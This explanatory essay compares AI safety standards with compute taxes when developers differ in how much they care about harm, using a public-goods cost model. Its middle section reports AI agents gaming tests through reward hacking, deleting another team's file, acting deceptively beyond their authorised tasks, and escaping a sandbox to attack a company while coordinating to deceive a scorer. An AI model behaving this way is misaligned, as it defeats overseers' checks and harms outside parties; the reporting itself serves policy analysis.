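# Safety standards or a tax on training compute: which raises safety effort when AI developers differ in how much they care?

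## What problem are safety standards and compute taxes meant to solve?

Governments can use safety standards and compute taxes to try to change how much safety effort developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make. Safety effort means the money, staff, time and computing power that a developer devotes to lowering the chance or size of harm from its models, for instance by testing them before release or guarding them against theft. A safety standard is a legal minimum for safety effort or for the safety achieved, and a developer earns nothing for exceeding it. A compute tax is a charge on each unit of computing power used to train a model, and the developer decides how much to use.

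Economists have long compared rules with prices, mostly as ways to control pollution, and they usually favour prices when firms differ in what it costs them to prevent harm. AI developers may also differ in how much they care about harm to other people, and it is less obvious whether rules or prices work better in that case.

### Why compute is a tempting thing to regulate

Training compute is the total number of arithmetical operations that specialised chips perform as a model adjusts to its training data. Heim and Koessler (2024) show how to calculate it in *Training Compute Thresholds*. One Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week, and multiplying that by the number of chips gives the compute of a week-long run. The largest run among the key figures of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 ×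 10²⁶ operations. That would take about 2.6 million A100 chips a week at full speed.

Chips are easier to regulate because they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four useful features: outsiders can detect large stocks of chips, suppliers can refuse to provide them, anyone can count them, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Training data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree, because people can copy them freely. Compute is also expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and find that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A tax on compute would therefore fall on one of a developer's large expenses.

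Ownership of AI compute is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But owning chips is a different business from training models on them. Epoch AI separately estimates that the five best-resourced developers of leading models together use probably less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI alone using 10% to 15%. A tax authority could find the owners fairly easily, but it would then have to work out which of their chips were training models, and for whom.

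Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. The European Union's AI Act uses it in roughly this way. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and advise against letting it determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. A tax would require a more accurate count than a filter does, because a filter can tolerate a crude count when training runs grow several-fold each year, while every miscounted operation changes a tax bill. No standard method of counting exists, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use in training.

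Most of the public argument about taxing AI is not about safety. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options that include taxes on data-centre electricity, chips and tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, traces the case for a compute tax to fears about lost jobs and a shrinking tax base, and disputes it on that ground. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers began choosing among taxes before saying what a tax was for. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, offer three possible purposes: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. The first is the one that matters for safety effort. Faivre and Cen regard taxes as a complement to other rules, so a government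 need not choose only one instrument.

### Who pays for safety, and who gains from it

Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on tests that would find and close a gap that would let criminals use its model to break into hospital networks. The tests would prevent $50 million of expected damage, of which $4 million would have fallen on the developer, in lost customers and legal costs, and the rest on hospitals and patients. Society would gain a net $40 million from the tests, but a developer that considers only its own finances will not run them because it would lose $6 million.

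The $46 million of damage to other people is an externality, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines in its guidelines for economic analysis as an effect of one party's decision on another's well-being that the market does not take into account. Protection from such break-ins is also a public good. It is non-rivalrous, because one hospital's safety takes nothing from another's, and non-excludable, because the developer cannot withhold it from hospitals that do not pay and so cannot charge for it. The knowledge behind the tests is partly a public good too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research has large up-front costs and benefits that spill over to others, both of which lead companies to do too little of it.

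Competition adds to the problem because a developer that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues observe. But the market does reward some safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. One firm might be a travel agency whose reputation suffers when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. Firms will pay more for a model that avoids such accidents, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even if it is never blamed. The provider may still invest too little, because its customers keep part of the gain. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and the provider's incentive comes from the firms' own losses. Harm to people who buy from neither the provider nor the firms creates no such demand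 for safety, so underinvestment in preventing that harm is likely to be worse.

A motivated developer, meaning one that gives more weight to harm to others than profit or law requires, might run the hospital tests anyway. *On the private provision of public goods* sets out economists' standard model of such voluntary contributions, in which each party chooses how much to contribute given what everyone else contributes. Among other things, the paper examines how far government provision displaces private giving. Similarly, an AI developer that cares only about total safety effort may do less once the law makes its rivals do more.

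### The kinds of standard and the kinds of price

Standards and prices each come in several forms.

| Instrument | What the government sets | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure standard | Steps that a developer must take | Test each new model for help with cyberattacks before release |
| Performance standard | A result that a developer must reach | The model refuses a given share of harmful requests in a test |
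| Technology standard | Equipment or methods that a developer must use | Keep the model on hardware of an approved design |
| Tax on harm | A charge per unit of harm | A charge that rises with the damage a model is likely to do |
| Tax on an input | A charge per unit of something used in production | A compute tax |
| Safety subsidy | A payment for safety | A refund of part of the cost of verified tests |
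| Tradable permits | A total, which firms divide by buying and selling permits | A cap on all training compute |

According to EPA's chapter on policy instruments, technology standards suit cases where harm is hard to measure and equipment is easy to inspect, but they give a firm no reason to look for a cheaper or better method. Performance standards let the firm choose its method. Neither kind rewards a firm for doing more than the minimum, even when doing more would cost it little. Limiting each source of pollution also doesn't limit the total, which still depends on how many sources there are and how much each produces. Similarly, a safety rule that applies to each AI model doesn't limit how many models developers may release.

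A tax meant to reduce an external cost is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist A. C. Pigou. The textbook chapter *Policies Toward Pollution* recounts that he stressed the usefulness of such taxes in his 1920 book *The Economics of Welfare*. The tax works best when its rate equals the damage done by the last unit of pollution, because the polluter then faces the full cost of its choice. This requires measurement. Regulators can measure emissions from a power station's chimney, but they cannot yet measure the chance that a model will help somebody attack a hospital. The EPA accepts a charge on a product as a fair substitute when the product is closely related to the damage, and the safety case for a compute tax depends on a similar link between compute and harm.

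Subsidies push a firm in the same direction as a tax on harm, but they have two drawbacks. They lower the firm's average costs, which encourages production and can raise total pollution even as each firm becomes cleaner. They also pay for things that people would have done anyway. When the US government offered rebates in 2009 to drivers who traded in old cars, researchers estimated that most of the money went to people who would have bought a vehicle that year regardless. A safety subsidy would have this problem especially with motivated developers. Tradable permits fix the quantity and let trading set the price. The economist Martin Weitzman gave a rule for when this is safer than fixing the price, and *Regulating by prices, quantities or both* (Hepburn, 2006) reviews the arguments.

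### Why economists usually prefer prices

The preference rests on the equimarginal principle that a group of firms reaches a given total at the lowest cost when the last unit costs each of them the same. The teaching notes *Exercise notes 3* illustrate this with two industries that must together cut pollution by 20 units. If industry 1 cuts q₁ units and industry 2 cuts q₂, the cost of one more unit is 30 + 3q₁ for industry 1 and 30 + 6q₂ for industry 2, so it rises twice as fast for industry 2.

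A uniform standard requires each industry to cut 10 units. The last unit then costs 60 for industry 1 and 90 for industry 2, so shifting cuts from industry 2 to industry 1 saves money until their marginal costs are equal. Setting 30 + 3q₁ equal to 30 + 6q₂ gives q₁ = 2q₂. Since the cuts must total 20 units, industry 1 should cut 13.3 and industry 2 should cut 6.7. The last unit then costs 70 for each industry. The total cost is 1,050 under the uniform standard and 1,000 under the cheaper split.

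A tax of 70 per unit of pollution produces that split without government orders. Each industry cuts pollution until cutting another unit would cost 70. The government doesn't need to know which industry has the lower costs, but it does need some idea of costs in general, or a few rounds of trial and error, to find the tax rate that yields 20 units.

In this example the saving is only about 5%, but in practice it can be much larger. The United States began a permit market for sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1995. In evaluations of its first phase, summarised by EPA, estimated compliance costs were 15% to 90% below those of equally strict direct rules. Firms traded with one another less than researchers had expected, so the market did not fully equalise marginal costs. EPA considers a standard reasonably cost-effective when firms have similar costs, because there is then little to save.

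### Cost, values and beliefs

The two industries differ only in their costs, but AI developers can differ in other ways too. Three developers might all decline to run the hospital tests for different reasons. One lacks the staff and tools, so it would have to pay twice as much as its rivals. Another could run the tests cheaply but gives little weight to harm to strangers. A third cares a good deal but thinks an attack is very unlikely. An outsider who looks only at spending can't tell these reasons apart.

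These are a cost difference, a motivation difference and a difference in beliefs about risk. A developer that weighs its options carefully goes on adding safety until

*cost of one more unit = private gain + (weight on others × harm to others it expects to prevent) + payment or tax saving for that unit*

The textbook argument lets the left-hand side vary between firms and treats the rest of the right-hand side as the same for all of them, usually zero. A common price then brings every firm to the same marginal cost. If developers differ in how much weight they give to others, two developers with identical costs choose different levels of safety effort under a common price, and the equimarginal principle fails. Different beliefs about harm have the same effect, but that case is more complicated because the developer that expects little harm may be right.

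No published paper appears to compare a safety standard with a compute tax when developers differ in their values, so whether the preference for prices still holds must be worked out from models that each cover part of the problem. A polluter can lower its emissions tax by cutting emissions, but a developer can't lower its compute tax by running more tests, and may owe more if the safety work itself involves training. The last term in the formula above is therefore zero or negative, so a compute tax can raise safety effort only indirectly, for example by changing the size of the model or how the developer divides its budget.

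### Three yardsticks

A policy can do well by one measure and badly by another. One measure is total safety effort, the sum of what all developers do. It is better to count this in tests run or flaws closed than in dollars, because a developer that learned to do the same tests at half the price would otherwise seem to have halved its effort. Another measure is the cost of reaching that total. In the example of the two industries, both schemes deliver 20 units and differ only in cost.

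Expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability, also depends on which developer's models the safety effort protects. Suppose the two industries are developers, the units are units of safety, and a missing unit does twice as much damage at developer 2 as at developer 1. The cheaper split saves 50 but moves 3.3 units away from the more dangerous developer. The added harm exceeds that saving if a unit at developer 1 prevents more than 15 of harm, and 15 is far below what either developer pays for its last unit. A tax on harm could account for the difference in damage by charging developer 2 a higher rate. A flat tax on compute would do so only if the more dangerous developer also used more compute. However, a compute tax might lower expected harm without raising safety effort if it led developers to train smaller and less capable models.

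## How much do AI developers differ in safety effort, and is motivation the reason?

AI developers differ widely on public measures of safety, but those measures capture safety effort only indirectly. Outsiders can grade what a company publishes and test how its models behave. They see much less of the money, staff time and compute the company devotes to safety, and they have to infer its motives.

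### What companies publish

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta followed with 1.32, ahead of the Chinese developers Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) failed overall. In existential safety, which concerns the control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival, the top three got only a D+ or a D, and the other six failed.

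These grades depend heavily on disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the evidence as largely public policies, research, reporting and what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute also sent each company a survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report, says that the four lowest-scoring companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not reply. Some of them may do safety work that the reviewers never saw, though a company with little to report also has little reason to reply. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing open models that users can download and modify. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

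### How often models cheat

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut to get credit for a task, for instance by tampering with the scoring, instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows results for some of the 20 models alongside their developers' grades.

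| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (Gray Swan) | Developer's score (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2.28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 2.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 2.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 2.01 |
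| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 2.01 |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is too large to be noise. Cheating rates are still a poor measure of a company's values, because two Google models are 55 percentage points apart, nearly as far as the 62 points between the best and worst models in the whole test. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated only six days apart, and Hydrogen, the smaller model, cheated more than twice as often.

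Training methods explain such gaps more easily than motivation does. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check and find ways to pass it without doing the work. A developer can therefore score badly because it wrote poor checks, then score well on its next model because it improved them.

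Rankings also change with the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for runner-up Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Britain's AI Security Institute gave five older models 475 runs each on hacking exercises. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, two Claude models cheated in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs and three GPT models in 11.4% to 14.1%. Anthropic did better than OpenAI on these exercises, the reverse of Gray Swan's result, but the closest Claude and GPT models differed by only about 11 runs. Google did best on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. iAfrica's *New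 Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two Gemini 4 models and 94.3% of the time against an open Nvidia model.

Cheating is also a weak sign of motivation because customers dislike it. A business doesn't want an agent that deletes its files, so a developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem, much as in Tsoy's model of the market for safe AI. Help with biological weapons is different because most of the victims would be outsiders. In the test of safeguards against such help, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. That is about a twofold difference, compared with a tenfold difference between the two models in cheating.

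### Costly choices

A decision that costs a developer money is usually better evidence of motivation than a test score. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the delay was about seven weeks at most. The successor has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, which fits the stated reason. But a deceptive agent that exceeds its authority is also hard to sell, so OpenAI might have shelved it without any concern for outsiders.

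Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is harder to explain as quality control because the model did not exist yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026 that also proposes legislation. He said that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks and use the time to improve security and alignment. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's measures as unilateral.

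Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains part of the difference. The estimate does not count any gains the company makes in security and alignment. It is also weak evidence about motive, since a developer that cares a great deal can still choose a measure that has little effect.

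An earlier pause at Anthropic did follow incidents. Claude models had begun hacking outside systems three times during a test, and Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions in a British government test. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that the company paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, and planned to have the evaluation group METR review the incidents. Either concern for others or damage control would explain this response.

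The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Its evidence predates the autumn delays, so the two companies that accepted those delays had relaxed their general pledges to pause months earlier.

### Why one decision reveals so little

The hospital example shows the problem in numbers. The tests cost $10 million and prevent $4 million of expected damage to the developer and $46 million to other people. Let *w* be the weight that the developer gives to other people's losses, from 0 for none to 1 for the same weight as its own. It runs the tests if

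4 + 46*w* ≥ 10

which means that *w* must be at least 0.13. An observer who knows all these figures and sees the developer run the tests can conclude that it values a dollar of someone else's loss at 13 cents or more.

But outsiders rarely know the figures. If the developer can run the tests for $5 million, a weight of 0.02 is enough. The same weight is enough at the full price if the developer thinks an attack is twice as likely, because it then expects the tests to save it $8 million and others $92 million. And if careful testing attracts customers worth another $6 million, even a developer with a weight of zero will run the tests. Outsiders see the same tests in every case.

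### Telling motivation from its rivals

Cost is a plausible explanation for small developers but a weaker one for xAI, whose Grok 4 is the largest training run among Epoch AI's key figures. A company that can afford such a run can afford a safety team, although it may pay more for each unit of safety if it lacks experienced staff. An offer of free help would distinguish cost from indifference. If an outside body tested models at no charge and kept the results confidential, a developer held back by cost would accept, while an indifferent one would have little reason to. Some of the institute's recommendations come close to such an offer because they require only modest effort. Mistral and DeepSeek, for example, had not published a full safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will manage risks. Such a document is cheap to write, although following it may be expensive.

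Mistral's low grade could reflect its leaders' beliefs about risk rather than a lack of concern. The Future of Life Institute criticises them for consistently playing down the risks of advanced AI, and people who sincerely expect little harm will do little to prevent it. A company's statements about risk may be self-serving, so how it handles its own money is a better guide to what it believes. A developer that buys insurance against an attack, or guards its own systems closely, evidently thinks an attack is possible, so disbelief would not explain a failure to protect its customers' neighbours.

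News that reaches all developers can help test whether beliefs or motivation explain their differences in safety effort. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. All developers could learn from this incident, so if their safety efforts became more alike afterwards, differences in belief had probably contributed to the earlier gap. Motivation would become a more likely explanation if their forecasts converged but their efforts did not, provided their costs were similar.

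Reputation is hard to rule out as an explanation because the people who publish these comparisons want companies to respond. The institute aims to create reputational pressure, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes for a "race to the top". The most useful evidence would be safety work that a company did not expect outsiders to see.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies may find some evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine unreleased models and records of internal use, then publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Records from before the agreement would be the most revealing, because OpenAI had no reason to prepare them for outside evaluators.

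OpenAI may have signed the agreement out of concern for its reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as employees after Anthropic had made that promise. OpenAI signed voluntarily but granted less access than Altman had promised. Matching a rival's promise and then delivering less looks more like public relations than steady concern for safety, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen the access later.

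Legal exposure has influenced what companies publish. As American and European compliance deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued fuller safety frameworks. The institute also attributes the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative. But law can't be the whole explanation. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary, and Mistral came last in the index despite being based in the European Union. It would help to compare one company's practices in countries with and without a legal duty. If the company took the same care in both, fear of the law would be a poor explanation.

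The last rival explanation is commercial position. The three companies with the highest grades also make the strongest public models, and they may take more care because they can afford to. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its IPO, which Zvi Mowshowitz covers in *AI #195*. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the offering at about $81 billion, so a six-week delay was unlikely to threaten the company's survival.

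Watching whether a developer keeps up its safety effort when its lead shrinks would not clearly reveal its motives. Some of the companies that weakened their pledges to pause cited competitors. They may have put profit first, or they may have cared about total harm and seen little use in pausing while less careful rivals carried on. Sharing a valuable safety method with competitors would be better evidence of concern about harm, especially if the company did so quietly, because a developer interested only in its own position would rather keep the advantage.

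### What this implies for q and V

A model of mixed motivation needs *q*, the share of developers that are motivated, and *V*, the weight that a motivated developer gives to the public good of safety when an unmotivated developer's weight is set to 1. The unmotivated weight is 1 rather than 0 because unmotivated developers also gain something from safety. In the hospital example, an unmotivated developer counts only the $4 million it would lose itself. A motivated developer that counts everyone's losses in full counts $50 million, so its *V* is 12.5. One that is only just willing to run the tests counts $10 million, so its *V* is 2.5.

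The evidence doesn't determine *q*. If the autumn delays show that OpenAI and Anthropic are motivated, and none of the other seven companies in the index is, *q* is two ninths, or 22%. It could be zero if reputation and commercial interest fully explain the delays. It could also be well above 22%, because a company that lacks skilled staff or expects little harm may care as much as the leaders. Counting companies may also be the wrong measure, since a motivated developer with a large share of the industry affects total harm more than a small one does.

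The evidence on *V* is weaker still. We can infer a lower limit on *V* from a developer's sacrifice only if we know what the developer gave up, how much harm it expected to prevent and what it gained in return. If the only benefit of Anthropic's delay were a postponement of two or three days, *V* might have to be very large to justify it. If the delay also protected Anthropic from theft of its models and won it goodwill, *V* could be close to 1. An argument for either standards or a compute tax is therefore weak if it depends on a particular value of *q* or *V*, and a sound argument should also hold if *q* is zero.

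## Why can a minimum standard beat a uniform price when motivation differs?

Economists usually prefer prices to standards because they assume that firms differ in their costs. *Public Policy and the Private Provision of Public Goods under Heterogeneous Preferences* (Jacobsen, LaRiviere and Price, 2017) examines the opposite case, in which everyone has the same costs but some people value the public good more than others do. It finds that a minimum standard then provides any given total of the public good at lower cost than a uniform subsidy. Its main examples are neighbourhoods where some households care more than others about tidy lawns and sound sidewalks. The same model can describe a small group of AI developers whose safety effort benefits all of them.

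### One cost curve and two kinds of developer

Each developer chooses its own effort, *x*, and the efforts add up to a total, *X*. Everyone benefits from the total, whoever supplies it. An unmotivated developer gets a benefit of *f*(*X*) and a motivated one gets *V* times as much, where *V* is greater than 1. A share *q* of the developers is motivated. Each developer takes the others' efforts as given and adds to its own until

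*cost of one more unit = weight × benefit of one more unit*

where the weight is *V* for a motivated developer and 1 for an unmotivated one.

Each extra unit of safety effort costs more than the last, and developers making the same effort face the same cost for the next unit. That seems reasonable for much safety work. A few days of testing may find a model's most obvious flaws, while rarer ones take more time and more specialised staff. A more motivated developer gets more from each unit, so it does more than the others, and its last unit costs more than theirs.

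Suppose one more unit of safety effort is worth $1 million to an unmotivated developer and $3 million to a motivated one, so *V* is 3. Suppose also that the cost of one more unit, in millions of dollars, equals the number of units the developer is already doing. Unmotivated developers stop at 1 unit and motivated developers at 3. If 40% of developers are motivated, the average is 1.8 units.

This division of the work violates the equimarginal principle even before the government acts. A motivated developer spends $3 million on its last unit of safety work when an unmotivated one could supply another for about $1 million, and the public benefits equally from either. Since all the developers have the same cost curve, the same total would cost least if they each did an equal amount.

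If each unit of safety work cost the same however much a developer had already done, it would not matter who did the work, and Jacobsen and colleagues find that a subsidy and a standard would be equally good. The waste from uneven effort also depends on developers doing the work themselves. Jacobsen, LaRiviere and Price (2012), in *Public Goods Provision in the Presence of Heterogeneous Green Preferences*, an early draft of the same work, note that unequal contributions add no cost when a public good is produced centrally, as a highway is. So the economic model fits a developer's tests of its own AI models better than its donations to a shared research institute, where a dollar buys the same research whoever gives it.

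### A subsidy keeps the gap and a standard closes it

Now suppose the government wants an average of 3 units. It could pay every developer the same subsidy, *s*, for each unit of effort. A motivated developer would stop at 3 + *s* units and an unmotivated one at 1 + *s*, for an average of 1.8 + *s*. To bring the average to 3, *s* must be 1.2, or $1.2 million a unit. Motivated developers then do 4.2 units and unmotivated ones do 2.2. Both do more than before, but the gap between them is still 2 units.

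A standard of 3 units raises unmotivated developers from 1 unit to 3 and doesn't change what motivated developers do, since they were already doing 3. The last unit then costs every developer $3 million.

With these costs, a developer that does *x* units spends *x*²/2 million dollars. Under the subsidy, a motivated developer spends $8.82 million and an unmotivated one spends $2.42 million, for an average of $4.98 million. Under the standard, every developer spends $4.50 million. The table also includes a less ambitious target of 2.4 units.

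| Policy | Motivated developer's effort | Unmotivated developer's effort | Average effort | Average cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.10 |
| Subsidy of 0.6 per unit | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.36 |
| Standard of 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.00 |
| Subsidy of 1.2 per unit | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.98 |
| Standard of 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.50 |

The saving of $0.48 million at the higher target is about 10% of the total cost. That total includes the $2.10 million that developers would have spent on average without any policy. The extra cost due to the policy falls from $2.88 million to $2.40 million, a saving of one sixth.

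Jacobsen and colleagues prove the general result for any cost curve that gets steadily steeper. If the target average is at least as high as the level motivated developers would choose on their own, the standard binds on everyone, so all developers do the same amount, which is the cheapest way to reach the total. A uniform subsidy can't achieve this because it gives every developer the same extra incentive, so the more motivated ones still do more.

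These figures count only what developers spend on safety. They exclude the subsidy itself, which moves money from taxpayers to developers without using up staff or chips. In the example, the government would pay $3.6 million per developer, 60% of it for effort developers would have made anyway. Raising that money through taxes usually has its own costs, and including them would increase the standard's advantage.

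### When the standard binds only on some

A government may want less safety effort than motivated developers already make. To reach an average of 2.4 units, it can set the standard at 2, because motivated developers will stay at 3 and only unmotivated developers have to change. This narrows the gap between the two groups from 2 units to 1. Because a gap remains, the standard no longer achieves the lowest possible cost, which would be $2.88 million with everyone at 2.4. At $3.00 million, it still achieves three quarters of the possible saving over the subsidy.

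Jacobsen and colleagues show that the standard always does better than the subsidy in this case too. The subsidy leads motivated developers to do more than under the standard, so for the same total safety effort, unmotivated developers must do less. This widens the gap between the two groups and raises the cost.

In the example so far, the benefit of one more unit has been constant. In the general model it can fall as the total grows, and a motivated developer will then cut back when the law makes others do more. Suppose the benefit to an unmotivated developer falls from $1 million to $0.9 million a unit as the average rises from 1.8 to 2.4. A motivated developer now chooses 2.7 units instead of 3, so the standard must be 2.2 to reach the target. If the government leaves it at 2, the average will be only 2.3.

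Jacobsen and colleagues count this retreat as a further advantage of the standard because it narrows the gap between the two kinds of developer. In this example it makes almost no difference to the comparison, because the lower benefit also narrows the gap under the subsidy, from 2 units to 1.8. The standard still beats the subsidy by about $0.36 million. A regulator would notice the retreat mainly because the standard raised effort by less than a simple forecast had predicted.

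### Why not pay each developer a different subsidy?

A subsidy could also close the gap if its rate depended on motivation. To bring everyone to 3 units, the government would pay unmotivated developers $2 million a unit and motivated developers nothing. In general, the rate for unmotivated developers must be higher by (*V* − 1) times the benefit of one more unit. Economists call such individual prices Lindahl prices, and Jacobsen and colleagues show that they can reach any total at the lowest cost.

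But a motivated developer would gain by posing as an unmotivated one. If it claimed the higher rate and kept doing its usual 3 units, it would collect $6 million for work it was already willing to do. Once everyone received $2 million a unit, motivated developers would do 5 units and unmotivated ones 3, raising the average to 3.8. To get back to its target, the government would have to return to the uniform subsidy of $1.2 million a unit.

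An official could hardly tell whether a developer was hiding its concern about risk to get a subsidy, because there is little public evidence of motives. Developers would also have a reason to hide any concern, because a company could lose its subsidy if its chief executive spoke up about risk. Jacobsen, LaRiviere and Price (2014), in the working paper *Public Goods Provision in the Presence of Heterogeneous Green Preferences*, add that people who qualify for the larger subsidy can buy the subsidised product and resell it to those who don't. AI developers might similarly resell subsidised testing equipment or services.

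A charge on shortfalls avoids this problem. Suppose each developer pays $2 million for every unit by which it falls short of 3. Each unit up to the third now gives an unmotivated developer $1 million in benefit and saves it $2 million in charges, so it does 3 units. A motivated developer does 3 units as before and pays nothing. The government doesn't need to know which developers are motivated, because the charge applies only to those that do fewer than 3 units.

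Jacobsen and colleagues make this point with American cars in a 2012 draft. They liken the gas guzzler tax to a minimum standard because it applied only to cars that got less than 22.5 miles per gallon. The fuel economy rules known as CAFE reward efficiency at every level, as a subsidy would, even though they look like a standard. They limit the average across all the cars a manufacturer sells, so selling an efficient car lets it sell an inefficient one. AI policies can be classified the same way, by whether they give developers who already do a lot a reason to do more. A fine for missing a safety minimum doesn't, so in this model it counts as a standard even though developers pay it in money.

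### The size of the saving

The saving is simple to calculate if the benefit of one more unit is constant and its cost rises in a straight line. Let *m* be the benefit of one more unit to an unmotivated developer, and let *kx* be the cost of one more unit to a developer that has already done *x*. A developer that does *x* units then spends *kx*²/2 in total.

Without a policy, motivated developers do *Vm*/*k* units and unmotivated developers *m*/*k*. A uniform subsidy adds *s*/*k* to both, so the gap between them is always

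*d* = *m*(*V* − 1)/*k*

Average cost depends on the average of *x*², which equals the square of the average effort plus the variance, a measure of how far efforts spread around that average. For two groups with shares *q* and 1 − *q*, the variance is *q*(1 − *q*)*d*². A standard that binds on everyone brings it to zero. The two policies have the same average effort, so their costs differ only by *k*/2 times the variance under the subsidy:

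*saving per developer = q(1 − q) × m²(V − 1)² / (2k)*

The example has *q* = 0.4, *V* = 3 and *m* = *k* = 1, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 4 / 2 = 0.48, as in the table.

Jacobsen and colleagues omit the 2 from this formula in their 2017 article and in the 2012 and 2014 drafts, and none of the three includes a derivation. Their version gives 0.96 for the example, twice the actual difference between 4.98 and 4.50. It can't be the saving per person if one more unit costs *kx*, as they assume. The error doesn't affect their conclusions about which policy is cheaper or what makes the saving grow, but anyone who puts numbers into the printed formula will get twice the standard's actual advantage.

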